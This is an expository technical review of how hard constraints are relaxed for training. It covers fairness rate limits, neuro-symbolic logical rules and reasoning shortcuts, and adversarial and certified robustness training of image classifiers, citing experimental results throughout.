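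They also give a condition under which a bounded relaxation is reliable. If every person's soft decision is within γ of 0 or 1, the real DDP can exceed the relaxed one by at most roughly γ, provided both are small. With a relaxed difference of 2% and γ = 5%, the real difference is at most about 7%. For a sigmoid whose input is multiplied by 50, γ = 5% requires every model output to be at least 0.06 from the threshold. The linear relaxation has no such guarantee because its values are unbounded.

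Khatti and colleagues report no extra difficulty in training with the sharper curve, despite its weak gradients. They used a second-order optimizer and computed each gradient over all the data in their main experiments. An engineer training on small batches with ordinary gradient descent may find the sharper curve harder to train with.

### Predictions crowded at the threshold

A relaxation that matches the real count very closely, or an exact method, can produce a classifier that obeys the fairness rule on the training data but breaks it on new people. Deza and colleagues noticed that such classifiers tend to give many people scores close to zero, so small changes in the inputs flip the decisions.

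In the example with ten scores, suppose four are +2 and six are −0.01. Exactly 40% are violations, so the set passes. If new data move every score up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, about three of the six negative scores cross zero and the violation rate rises to about 70%. The original set would have failed under an ordinary sigmoid, because the mean of the ten sigmoid values is 0.65.

Crowding is a natural result of optimizing an exact count. Moving a score across the threshold helps to satisfy the rule, but moving it further usually lowers accuracy without helping to satisfy the rule. One of the algorithms that Deza and colleagues propose adjusts one weight at a time. The best value for a weight is always either the value that would be best if fairness were ignored or one that puts somebody's score exactly on a threshold. Their formulation lets the solver count a person exactly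 on the threshold as accepted or rejected, whichever helps.

Sharp sigmoids probably encourage the same behaviour in gradient descent. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that as a smoothed threshold gets sharper, the gradient of the fairness term concentrates on examples at the decision boundary. At a temperature of 0.02, an output 0.02 from the threshold gets over 4,000 times the gradient of an output 0.2 away. The fairness term therefore has almost no effect on a score once it is well past the threshold.

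The loose relaxations of Zafar and of Zhang and colleagues partly avoid crowding because they keep rewarding scores that move away from zero. Deza and colleagues get a similar effect with a tight relaxation by requiring similar rates at several artificial thresholds, evenly spaced on both sides of zero, even when only the decision at zero matters. The added thresholds encourage the classifier to keep its scores away from zero.

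They tested this by training logistic regression to recognize smiles, using 1,000 CelebA examples with half held out. The exact method did best on the training half. On the held-out half, the relaxation with 15 thresholds did about as well and reached levels of fairness that the older convex relaxations couldn't. This was a single small experiment with a linear model, so it doesn't show how badly predictions crowd in deep networks.

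### When a relaxation is good enough

When the rule limits a single rate, bounding a hinge by the real limit or a sigmoid by half of it guarantees that any model meets the rule on the data used for the constraint. Both bounds may also reject classifiers that obey the rule, so the engineer only has to check that the trained classifier is still accurate enough. Some extra margin is needed if the rule must hold on new data or if the constraint is estimated from a sample.

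For a rule that compares two rates, a simple model with a linear relaxation is a reasonable first attempt, but results on CelebA show that it is not safe. A sharp sigmoid is a better choice with a complex model. Counting the scores close to the threshold is useful because they weaken the guarantee of Khatti and colleagues, and the decisions based on them are the most likely to flip on new data.

A soft rate needs no correction if the finished system decides at random, using the network's outputs as probabilities, because the soft rate is then the expected rate of real decisions. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) use this probabilistic form in training in *FAIRRET*, a software framework for fairness penalties, and note that it only approximates fairness for hard decisions. Few banks would want to decide loans at random, however, so most systems will apply a cut-off. A relaxation is also good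 enough when researchers are studying the relaxed problem itself. For example, *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) uses convex versions of a fairness constraint on COMPAS to compare optimization algorithms.

On some datasets, the constraint changes the model so little that the choice of relaxation hardly matters. In the experiments of Khatti and colleagues, the constraint began to affect the law-school model only when they required a δ between 0.7 and 0.8. It began to affect the Adult model between 0.3 and 0.4, so a four-fifths rule requires a much larger change to that model.

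Zhang and colleagues describe a way to test for slack without training a model under the constraint. For each combination of features, the test compares group A's share of the people who have it with A's share of the whole population. Accepting only the combinations where A is over-represented gives the largest possible gap in acceptance rates in A's favor, and accepting only the others gives the largest gap against A. If both gaps are within the tolerance, every classifier that uses those features is fair on that data.

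Their example is a college that admits students based only on whether their grades are high or low. If 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, the four possible rules give differences of 0, 0.03, −0.03 and 0, all within a tolerance of 0.05. The test is most useful for coarse data like this. If every person has a different combination of features, some classifier can accept everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the extreme differences are −1 and 1 and the test can't rule anything out.

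## Training a network to obey logical rules

A logical rule applies to each case separately and links several outputs, unlike a fairness rule, which limits a rate over many people. For example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and no row of a Sudoku grid can contain the same digit twice. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, turn such rules into a loss in three main ways.

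### From a rule to a loss

Take the rule "p or q", and suppose the network's outputs for p and q are both 0.4:

```
probability:   1 − (1 − 0.4)·(1 − 0.4)   =  0.64
fuzzy logic:   0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4·0.4       =  0.64
threshold:     p = 0, q = 0              →  rule broken
```

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the probability route. It treats each output as the independent probability that a statement is true, and adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that total, here 0.45. Fuzzy logic, used in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), treats the outputs as degrees of truth and replaces "and" and "or" with formulas. The third route rounds each output to zero or one at a threshold of 0.5, checks the rule on the results, and trains with a straight-through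 estimator (STE), which gives the rounding step an invented derivative.

When two statements are joined by "or", a soft score above 0.75 guarantees that at least one output passes the threshold. For longer rules, 0.75 is not enough. With ten statements and every output at 0.4, the soft score is 0.994, but the thresholded rule is still broken. The semantic loss then gives each output a gradient about 90 times smaller than it would with two statements, so a small opposing gradient from the task loss can keep the rule broken.

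Probability and product fuzzy logic agree on "p or q" but not in general. When p is 0.4, "p or p" has a probability of 0.4 but a fuzzy value of 0.64, and "p or not p", which is always true, has a probability of 1 but a fuzzy value of 0.76. Fuzzy losses therefore depend on how the engineer writes the rule. Xu and colleagues proved that logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss, and that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all their axioms.

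Some fuzzy formulas also reintroduce the flat regions they are meant to remove. The Łukasiewicz version of "p and q" is max(p + q − 1, 0), which is zero and has zero gradient when both outputs are 0.4. If "p or q" is computed as the larger of p and q, only one of them receives a gradient. *logLTN* (2023) cites an earlier comparison of such formulas that found the product version most suitable for training.

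The semantic loss can take a very long time to compute for complicated rules, because twenty yes-or-no outputs already have about a million combinations. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. If an image shows that exactly one of p and q is true but not which one, the correct outputs are 0.5 and 0.5. Treating these as independent gives "p or q" a probability of only 0.75, although it certainly holds.

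A network can reach a low semantic loss and still violate its rules many times. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) measured how consistently networks trained with the semantic loss obeyed their rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.23 to 0.42 on Sudoku and 0.21 to 0.22 on another hard task. The paper also tested a layer that builds the rule into the prediction, so its outputs always satisfy the rule.

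### Thresholded rules with a straight-through estimator

Yang, Lee and Park (2022), in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, developed the threshold route into a general method called CL-STE. It starts by rewriting the rules as clauses, which are lists of statements or negated statements of which at least one must be true. For example, "if a and b, then c" becomes "not a, or not b, or c". A matrix stores one clause per row, with 1 for a statement, −1 for a negated one and 0 for an absent one. Here is their example with two clauses, where the training label shows that a is true:

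```
                          a     b     c
clause 1                 −1    −1     1     # not a, or not b, or c
clause 2                 −1     1     0     # not a, or b

network outputs          0.3   0.1   0.9
after threshold at 0.5    0     0     1
after inserting a = 1     1     0     1
```

Clause 1 holds and clause 2 is broken. The loss has three main terms:

- *Deduce* counts the broken clauses in which the known facts leave only one way out. Since a is true, clause 2 requires b to be true.
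- *Unsat* is the share of all clauses that are broken.
- *Sat* always equals zero but has a nonzero derivative, which strengthens the current values in clauses that already hold.

A fourth term keeps the network's raw outputs small, because the softmax or sigmoid that turns them into probabilities is nearly flat for large ones. With the identity as the invented derivative, the three main terms give these gradients:

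| Term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduce | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unsat | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sat | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

A negative gradient raises the output, so the update raises *b* and *c*. Known facts such as *a* receive no gradient. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever *deduce* gives an output a gradient, that output's total gradient has the same sign as the *deduce* gradient. They also proved that the three terms sum to zero exactly when every clause holds.

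The gradient is less reliable when no facts are known, because each clause contributes separately. Suppose exactly one of p and q must be true, which is expressed by the clauses "p or q" and "not p, or not q". If both outputs are 0.4, both become 0. The broken first clause gives each output a gradient of −0.5, but the satisfied second clause gives +0.5. The two cancel, leaving no gradient to correct the broken rule.

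If a rule requires exactly one of ten outputs to be true and all ten are off, the gradient pushes them all further down. The rule is encoded as one clause requiring at least one true output and 45 clauses that each forbid two outputs from both being true. With every output off, each one appears in nine satisfied clauses and only one broken clause, so the satisfied clauses outweigh the broken one. Labels or known facts have to get the network out of this state. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradients are local and may not reflect the rules as a whole, but they accept this in exchange for much faster computation.

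### Digit addition and Sudoku

In the digit-addition experiment, a convolutional network had to learn to read handwritten digits from labels that gave only their sums. It trained for one pass through the data, which had 30,000 examples for one-digit numbers and 15,000 for two-digit numbers. The comparison methods, DeepProbLog and NeurASP, use symbolic reasoning to compute the gradient. The table gives the training time and the share of individual digits the network read correctly after training.

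| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.36%, 2,565 s | 97.57%, 22,699 s | over 24 hours |
| NeurASP | 97.87%, 292 s | 97.85%, 1,682 s | over 24 hours |
| CL-STE | 97.48%, 22 s | 98.12%, 92 s | 97.78%, 402 s |

CL-STE was about as accurate and far faster, partly because it can process examples in batches on a graphics processor. The paper doesn't give the share of sums that were correct. If reading errors are independent, an accuracy of 97.48% per digit means roughly 5% of one-digit sums contain a misread digit. For three-digit numbers, with six images per sum, the share is about 13%.

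The Sudoku experiment used 70,000 puzzles, 80% for training and 20% for testing, each with an average of 43 digits filled in. Encoding the rules took 8,991 clauses over 729 statements such as "row 1, column 2 contains a 9". The networks trained on rules received no solutions. Yang and colleagues measured the share of test boards with every cell correct, both when the network filled all cells at once and when it filled only the cell with its most confident prediction, then ran again on the updated board.

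| Training | Time | All cells at once | One cell at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions as labels | 163 min | 0.94% | 23.3% |
| Rules, with NeurASP | 13,230 min | 1.69% | 66.5% |
| Rules, with CL-STE | 813 min | 2.38% | 93.7% |

These figures also measure how often the boards obey the rules. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a completed board that keeps the given digits is wrong exactly when it breaks a rule. The CL-STE network therefore broke a rule on 97.6% of boards when it filled in every cell at once, and on 6.3% when it filled in one cell at a time. Most of its success depends on the procedure used after training. On harder puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, cell-by-cell accuracy fell to 27.4%.

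The choice of STE mattered on some tasks but not others. In the hardest comparison, the network received five digit images and another digit, and the label was whether that digit appeared among the images. Thresholding the raw outputs with the identity derivative gave a digit accuracy of 51.1%, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points between runs. A clipped derivative, which is zero for raw outputs beyond −1 and 1, raised the accuracy to 88.0%. Turning the outputs into probabilities before the threshold, which makes the identity and clipped derivatives the same, gave 95.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On a task that required recognizing arithmetic operators, all three versions scored 100%.

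### Correct sums from wrong digits

A network can also satisfy every rule exactly and still be wrong about what its inputs show. Suppose it reads each image separately, and training includes only these four pairs of digits:

| Images | Label | Correct reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 1 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 1 |
| 3, 4 | 7 | 3 + 4 | 4 + 3 |

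The swapped network reads 1 as 2, 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 3. It gets all four sums right, so its training loss is as low as the correct network's. But it gives 4 as the sum of two images of a 1.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as a solution that reaches the best possible training loss with symbols that don't have the intended meaning. They also show how to count the shortcuts that assign each true concept one fixed reading: go through every possible relabelling of the concepts and keep those that give the correct label on every combination in the training data.

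In the small example, the digit 1 can be read as 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each choice fixes the readings of the other three digits, so there are four labellings, three of them shortcuts. If the network processes both images together, it can assign a separate reading to every pair. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, six to 5 and eight to 7, which allows 4 × 6 × 6 × 8 = 1,152 labellings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a network reads every pair that sums to 10 as an 8 and a 2.

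This differs from surrogate exploitation, in which the network still breaks the hard constraint. Here the constraint holds, and the correct and swapped networks have the same loss, so a more accurate gradient wouldn't favour either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) makes the similar point that relaxing the rules usually preserves the solutions that already fit the labels, including the unintended ones.

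Rules that contain "if" can have an even simpler unwanted solution. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always answering "not P", without learning Q. The surrogate can encourage this. If P is 0.6 and Q is 0.1, the soft score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Its slope is −0.9 for P and 0.6 for Q, so training lowers P faster than it raises Q. CL-STE would push both equally hard. For the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", lowering P trains the network not to detect pedestrians.

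### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. For each method, they collected 30 runs with nearly optimal training likelihood and counted how many had learned a shortcut. Every run had learned one when the task was to predict whether the sum of three bits is odd. On digit addition, the shares were 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

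The share fell to 0% everywhere when they restricted the network so that each predicted concept could depend only on the matching true concept. For digits, an engineer can do this by applying the same network to each image separately. Complete data then rule out every swap, because the data include pairs such as 1 + 1 = 2. This probably explains why the networks of Yang and colleagues learned to read digits correctly from sums alone.

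Reading each digit separately isn't enough when the data are incomplete. In a second experiment, training covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores, first for the sums and then for the digits. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
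|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Labels for some digits | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Digit labels, entropy term and reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The entropy term rewards the network for predicting all ten digits about equally often. Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the image from the predicted digit and a description of the handwriting style, which discourages reading two different digits as the same one. No single addition worked for all three methods, and the semantic loss never got above 61.5 on the digits with any combination. Its sums stayed nearly perfect, so checking only the sums would not have revealed the misread digits.

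These experiments use artificial tasks, but Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in real driving scenes. A network had to identify 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and use them to infer whether the car should stop, move forward or turn. They used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the predicted actions comply with the rules. The network scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts.

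### Ruling out the wrong meanings

A second task that uses the same concepts can remove many shortcuts. In the small example, the product of 1 and 4 is 4, but the swapped network gets 2 × 3 = 6. In a related experiment with digits, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on sums, on products or on both. The digit score was almost zero with sums alone and between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone. With both, it was at least 98.3 for every method.

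One can sometimes work out before training whether a set of rules fixes the meanings of its symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are exchanges of symbols that leave every rule satisfied. For example, if the rules fall into groups that share no symbols, symbols can swap within one group without affecting the others. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when such symmetries account for the alternative solutions of real rules.

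When the data fit several readings of the concepts, the network should ideally be uncertain, and *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends spreading probability evenly over those readings. Networks that predict each concept independently can't do this without a penalty. In the small example, a network that gives each image of a 1 or a 2 a 50% chance of being either digit assigns only 50% probability to the correct sum of 3, because the rest goes to 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Training therefore favours a confident guess, which may be the swapped one. An ensemble of networks trained to differ from each other, or a network that predicts the concepts jointly, can represent the uncertainty.

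Labelling the concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, but it is expensive. In the driving task, it raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Newer methods try to use less labelling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) relies on prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept, while *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about how the hidden concepts are related.

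### What exact satisfaction shows

If a trained network satisfies every rule on the training data, its thresholded outputs obey the rules as written on those inputs. A layer that enforces the rules by construction guarantees this for all inputs. Training with a loss gives no such guarantee, and the network's violation rate can rise sharply on harder cases, as it did in Sudoku.

The written rule may also differ from the intended one. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* describes a formula that allowed only 2% of the combinations it should have allowed. A network that obeyed this formula perfectly would reject most of the correct answers in its training data.

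*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) stresses that exact satisfaction also does not show that the symbols mean what the engineer intended. A mismatch may be harmless if the system only has to give the same answers on similar data, but it becomes dangerous when another system reuses the symbols. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that stops correctly for pedestrians because it mistakes them for red lights. If engineers then put the same network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

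A small set of labelled concepts can reveal many of these errors. In the digit example, one labelled image of any of the four digits is enough to tell the correct reading from the other three readings. A consistent swap affects nearly every image of a symbol, so a few labelled images per symbol should expose it, while rare misreadings take many more. The labels must also be correct. In the driving data, many of the concepts needed for a left turn were wrongly labelled absent, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict them that way.

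## Robustness trained against a weaker test

An image classifier is robust on a photograph if no small change to the pixels makes its answer wrong. This is a pointwise constraint, which has to hold for every input and not just on average. In the usual version, each pixel value may change by at most ε:

```
for every x' with |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i:   predicted class of x' = correct class of x
```

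Researchers often set ε to 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change that is hard to see. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so checking only the combinations of each value's two extremes would take 2³⁰⁷² tests. Exact verifiers avoid most of these tests, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Training would ideally minimize the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in this box of permitted inputs. As De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains, practical methods replace it with a lower or a higher number:

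```
loss at an input found by an attack  ≤  worst-case loss  ≤  loss from provable bounds
```

An attack searches for a permitted input with a high loss but can miss the worst one, so a network that withstands the attack may still break the constraint. Provable bounds cover every permitted input, but they also include outputs that no permitted input produces, so they may reject a network that meets the constraint. The sigmoid and hinge versions of a rate limit have the same two weaknesses.

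### One-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training attacks every batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images. The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the slope of the loss for each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the slope each time and clips any change larger than ε:

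```
FGSM:   δ = ε · sign(slope at x)
PGD:    repeat   δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(slope at x + δ), −ε, ε )
```

A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations per batch, while FGSM needs one. FGSM finds the worst input exactly if the loss is linear inside the box, but its single long step can overshoot if the loss curves.

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. The table shows the margin along the attack direction for two networks.

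| Distance moved | Straight network | Curved network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2/255 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 6/255 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 8/255 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The worst margin is −0.6 in both networks. FGSM finds it in the straight network, and the weight update then raises it. In the curved network, FGSM steps past the errors to a point where the margin is 1, so training doesn't correct them. PGD with steps of 2/255 would reach the error at 4/255.

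### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with FGSM can change from the straight kind to the curved kind in the middle of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this failure catastrophic overfitting. Their FGSM-trained network classified 85.18% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% after a 50-step PGD attack. Starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box raised accuracy under attack to 44.01%, and lengthening the step slightly to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. That training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training, which reached 50.69%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy under attack was 0.00% again, even with the random start.

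*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the collapse during training. Until about epoch 23, the average PGD loss was at most 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM was a good substitute for PGD. Then, within one epoch, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine between the loss gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its box fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the loss had gone from nearly linear to strongly curved.

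This is an especially clear case of surrogate exploitation. The network passes the test used in training almost perfectly but violates the hard constraint on every image. Once FGSM stops finding errors, training on its output resembles ordinary training, so robustness doesn't return by itself.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every pixel by exactly ε up or down, which removes the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and a linear estimate is more accurate for smaller changes. FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start also only delayed the failure to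 a larger ε, since it worked up to 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy at 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a shallow network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes a low cosine. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

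### Newer explanations

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. The network, trained at 8/255, had high accuracy at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists changes of particular sizes instead of all changes up to a limit.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed 44–46% accurate under attack throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within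 7.5% of its level along the whole line, while robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the weights drift because returning would barely lower the training loss.

It is less clear whether training also rewards the collapse. FGSM accuracy doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, which suggests that it does, but Pan found no lower training loss at the collapsed end of the line. Unlike them, Pan trained with heavily softened labels, and loss and accuracy don't always move together. Logging the FGSM loss batch by batch in both set-ups would help settle the question.

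Other researchers describe the same event in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the training attack as a kind of trigger that the network learns to recognize, like the trigger for a planted backdoor. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. These accounts are compatible with one another and with a curved loss surface.

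### Preventing the collapse

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack when the loss curves. It compares the slope before the step with the slope after it, using gradients that training computes anyway. If v is 1 when the slope is unchanged and lower when it has weakened or turned, the longest permitted step is

```
longest step = 0.02 / (1 − v),   but at most 2ε
```

Each pixel moves by a random amount up to a limit that depends on v. At ε = 8/255, the limit is the full 16/255 when v is 0.8, about 10/255 when v is 0.5, and about 5/255 when v is 0.

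The benefit is largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy there, while two earlier one-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, reached 1.90% and 1.89%. The earlier methods used the best settings from their own papers, but a search for better ones found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets. Removing SORA's random step sizes lowered its accuracy against ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.23%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the accuracy of the attack matters more than its variety, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of varied attacks.

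Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In one run, this threshold gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 points gave 7.94% because the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged. The method also needs a training loss that keeps the average robust, so it doesn't work with plain FGSM. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

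Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, best checkpoint | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
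| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |

The best one-step methods nearly match PGD with averaged weights in less than half the time. Pan and Yao helped invent one of them, LIET, but NuAT, from another group, did equally well. The choice of method matters more on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, where NuAT reached only 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights.

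Even a multi-step attack can miss a collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack exposed the failure. In the benchmark, a method called ELLE averaged 50.7% against ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs at 47% and one at 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures, so one run had probably collapsed without the ten-step attack revealing it. All these accuracies are upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could find more violations. A score of 50% under AutoAttack means the true violation rate is at least 50%.

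### Bounds that prove robustness

Certified training works from the other side, with bounds that no permitted input can exceed. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range and passes the ranges from layer to layer:

```
linear layer:   new centre = W · centre + b
                new radius = |W| · radius
ReLU:           [lower, upper]  →  [max(lower, 0), max(upper, 0)]
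```

The training loss uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores higher than the others, the network provably meets the constraint for that image.

The ranges are often much too wide because IBP doesn't account for how units depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and two hidden units both compute max(x, 0), so each lies between 0 and 1. If the output is the first unit minus the second, it is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. Tighter relaxations, such as CROWN, preserve some of these dependencies by expressing each unit's bounds as linear formulas in the input.

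Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and measured the share of test images they could prove robust. They set ε to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A higher tightness score means the relaxation certified more images on an ordinary network.

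| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Digits certified | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Gradient descent must be failing to find the best possible network for hBox. The bounds themselves can't be the reason, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so its best network certifies at least as many images as the best one for IBP.

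Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. One is that the bounds from some relaxations jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, a network with output max(x + w, 0) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1, has a lowest output of 1 for any w from −1 to 1. CROWN chooses between two formulas for its lower bound depending on the sign of w, and gives 1 if w is at most 0 but only w if w is positive. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and rises with w, so training to raise it increases w, even though a small decrease to 0 would give the correct bound of 1. IBP gives 1 for every w in this range.

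The other obstacle is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while those of CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of polynomials. The degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in a network with three layers of weights and 100 units per layer. Such functions can have many poor local optima. Jovanović and colleagues tried to improve the relaxations one property at a time, but improving one usually made another worse, and no modified version beat IBP.

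### Where the dispute stands

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) showed that the paradox can disappear with a different optimizer. The method averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, much as Yang and Aamodt do to estimate a gradient through rounding. Averaging removes the jumps and flattens poor local optima. In one comparison, networks trained with ordinary gradients were certified on 91.23% of images with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly (mathematically the same as CROWN). With smoothing, the figures were 90.46% with IBP and 91.88% with DeepPoly.

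This supports the explanation that tight bounds are hard to optimize, though the best smoothed result was only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP. The amount of smoothing also matters. Random changes of size 0.000001 left a bad minimum in the loss, while changes of size 0.0005 made the loss almost flat and removed the useful minimum along with the bad one.

Most of the field has kept IBP and made its loss less strict. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as the core of all recent leading methods. One of them, MTL-IBP, mixes the two stand-ins for the worst case:

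```
loss = α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)
```

Another method, SABR, computes intervals for only a small box around an input that an attack has found. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A slower verifier provides the guarantee by checking the trained network on each image. De Palma reports that training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one further improves the balance between ordinary accuracy and certified robustness, but certified networks still have lower ordinary accuracy than networks trained only against attacks.

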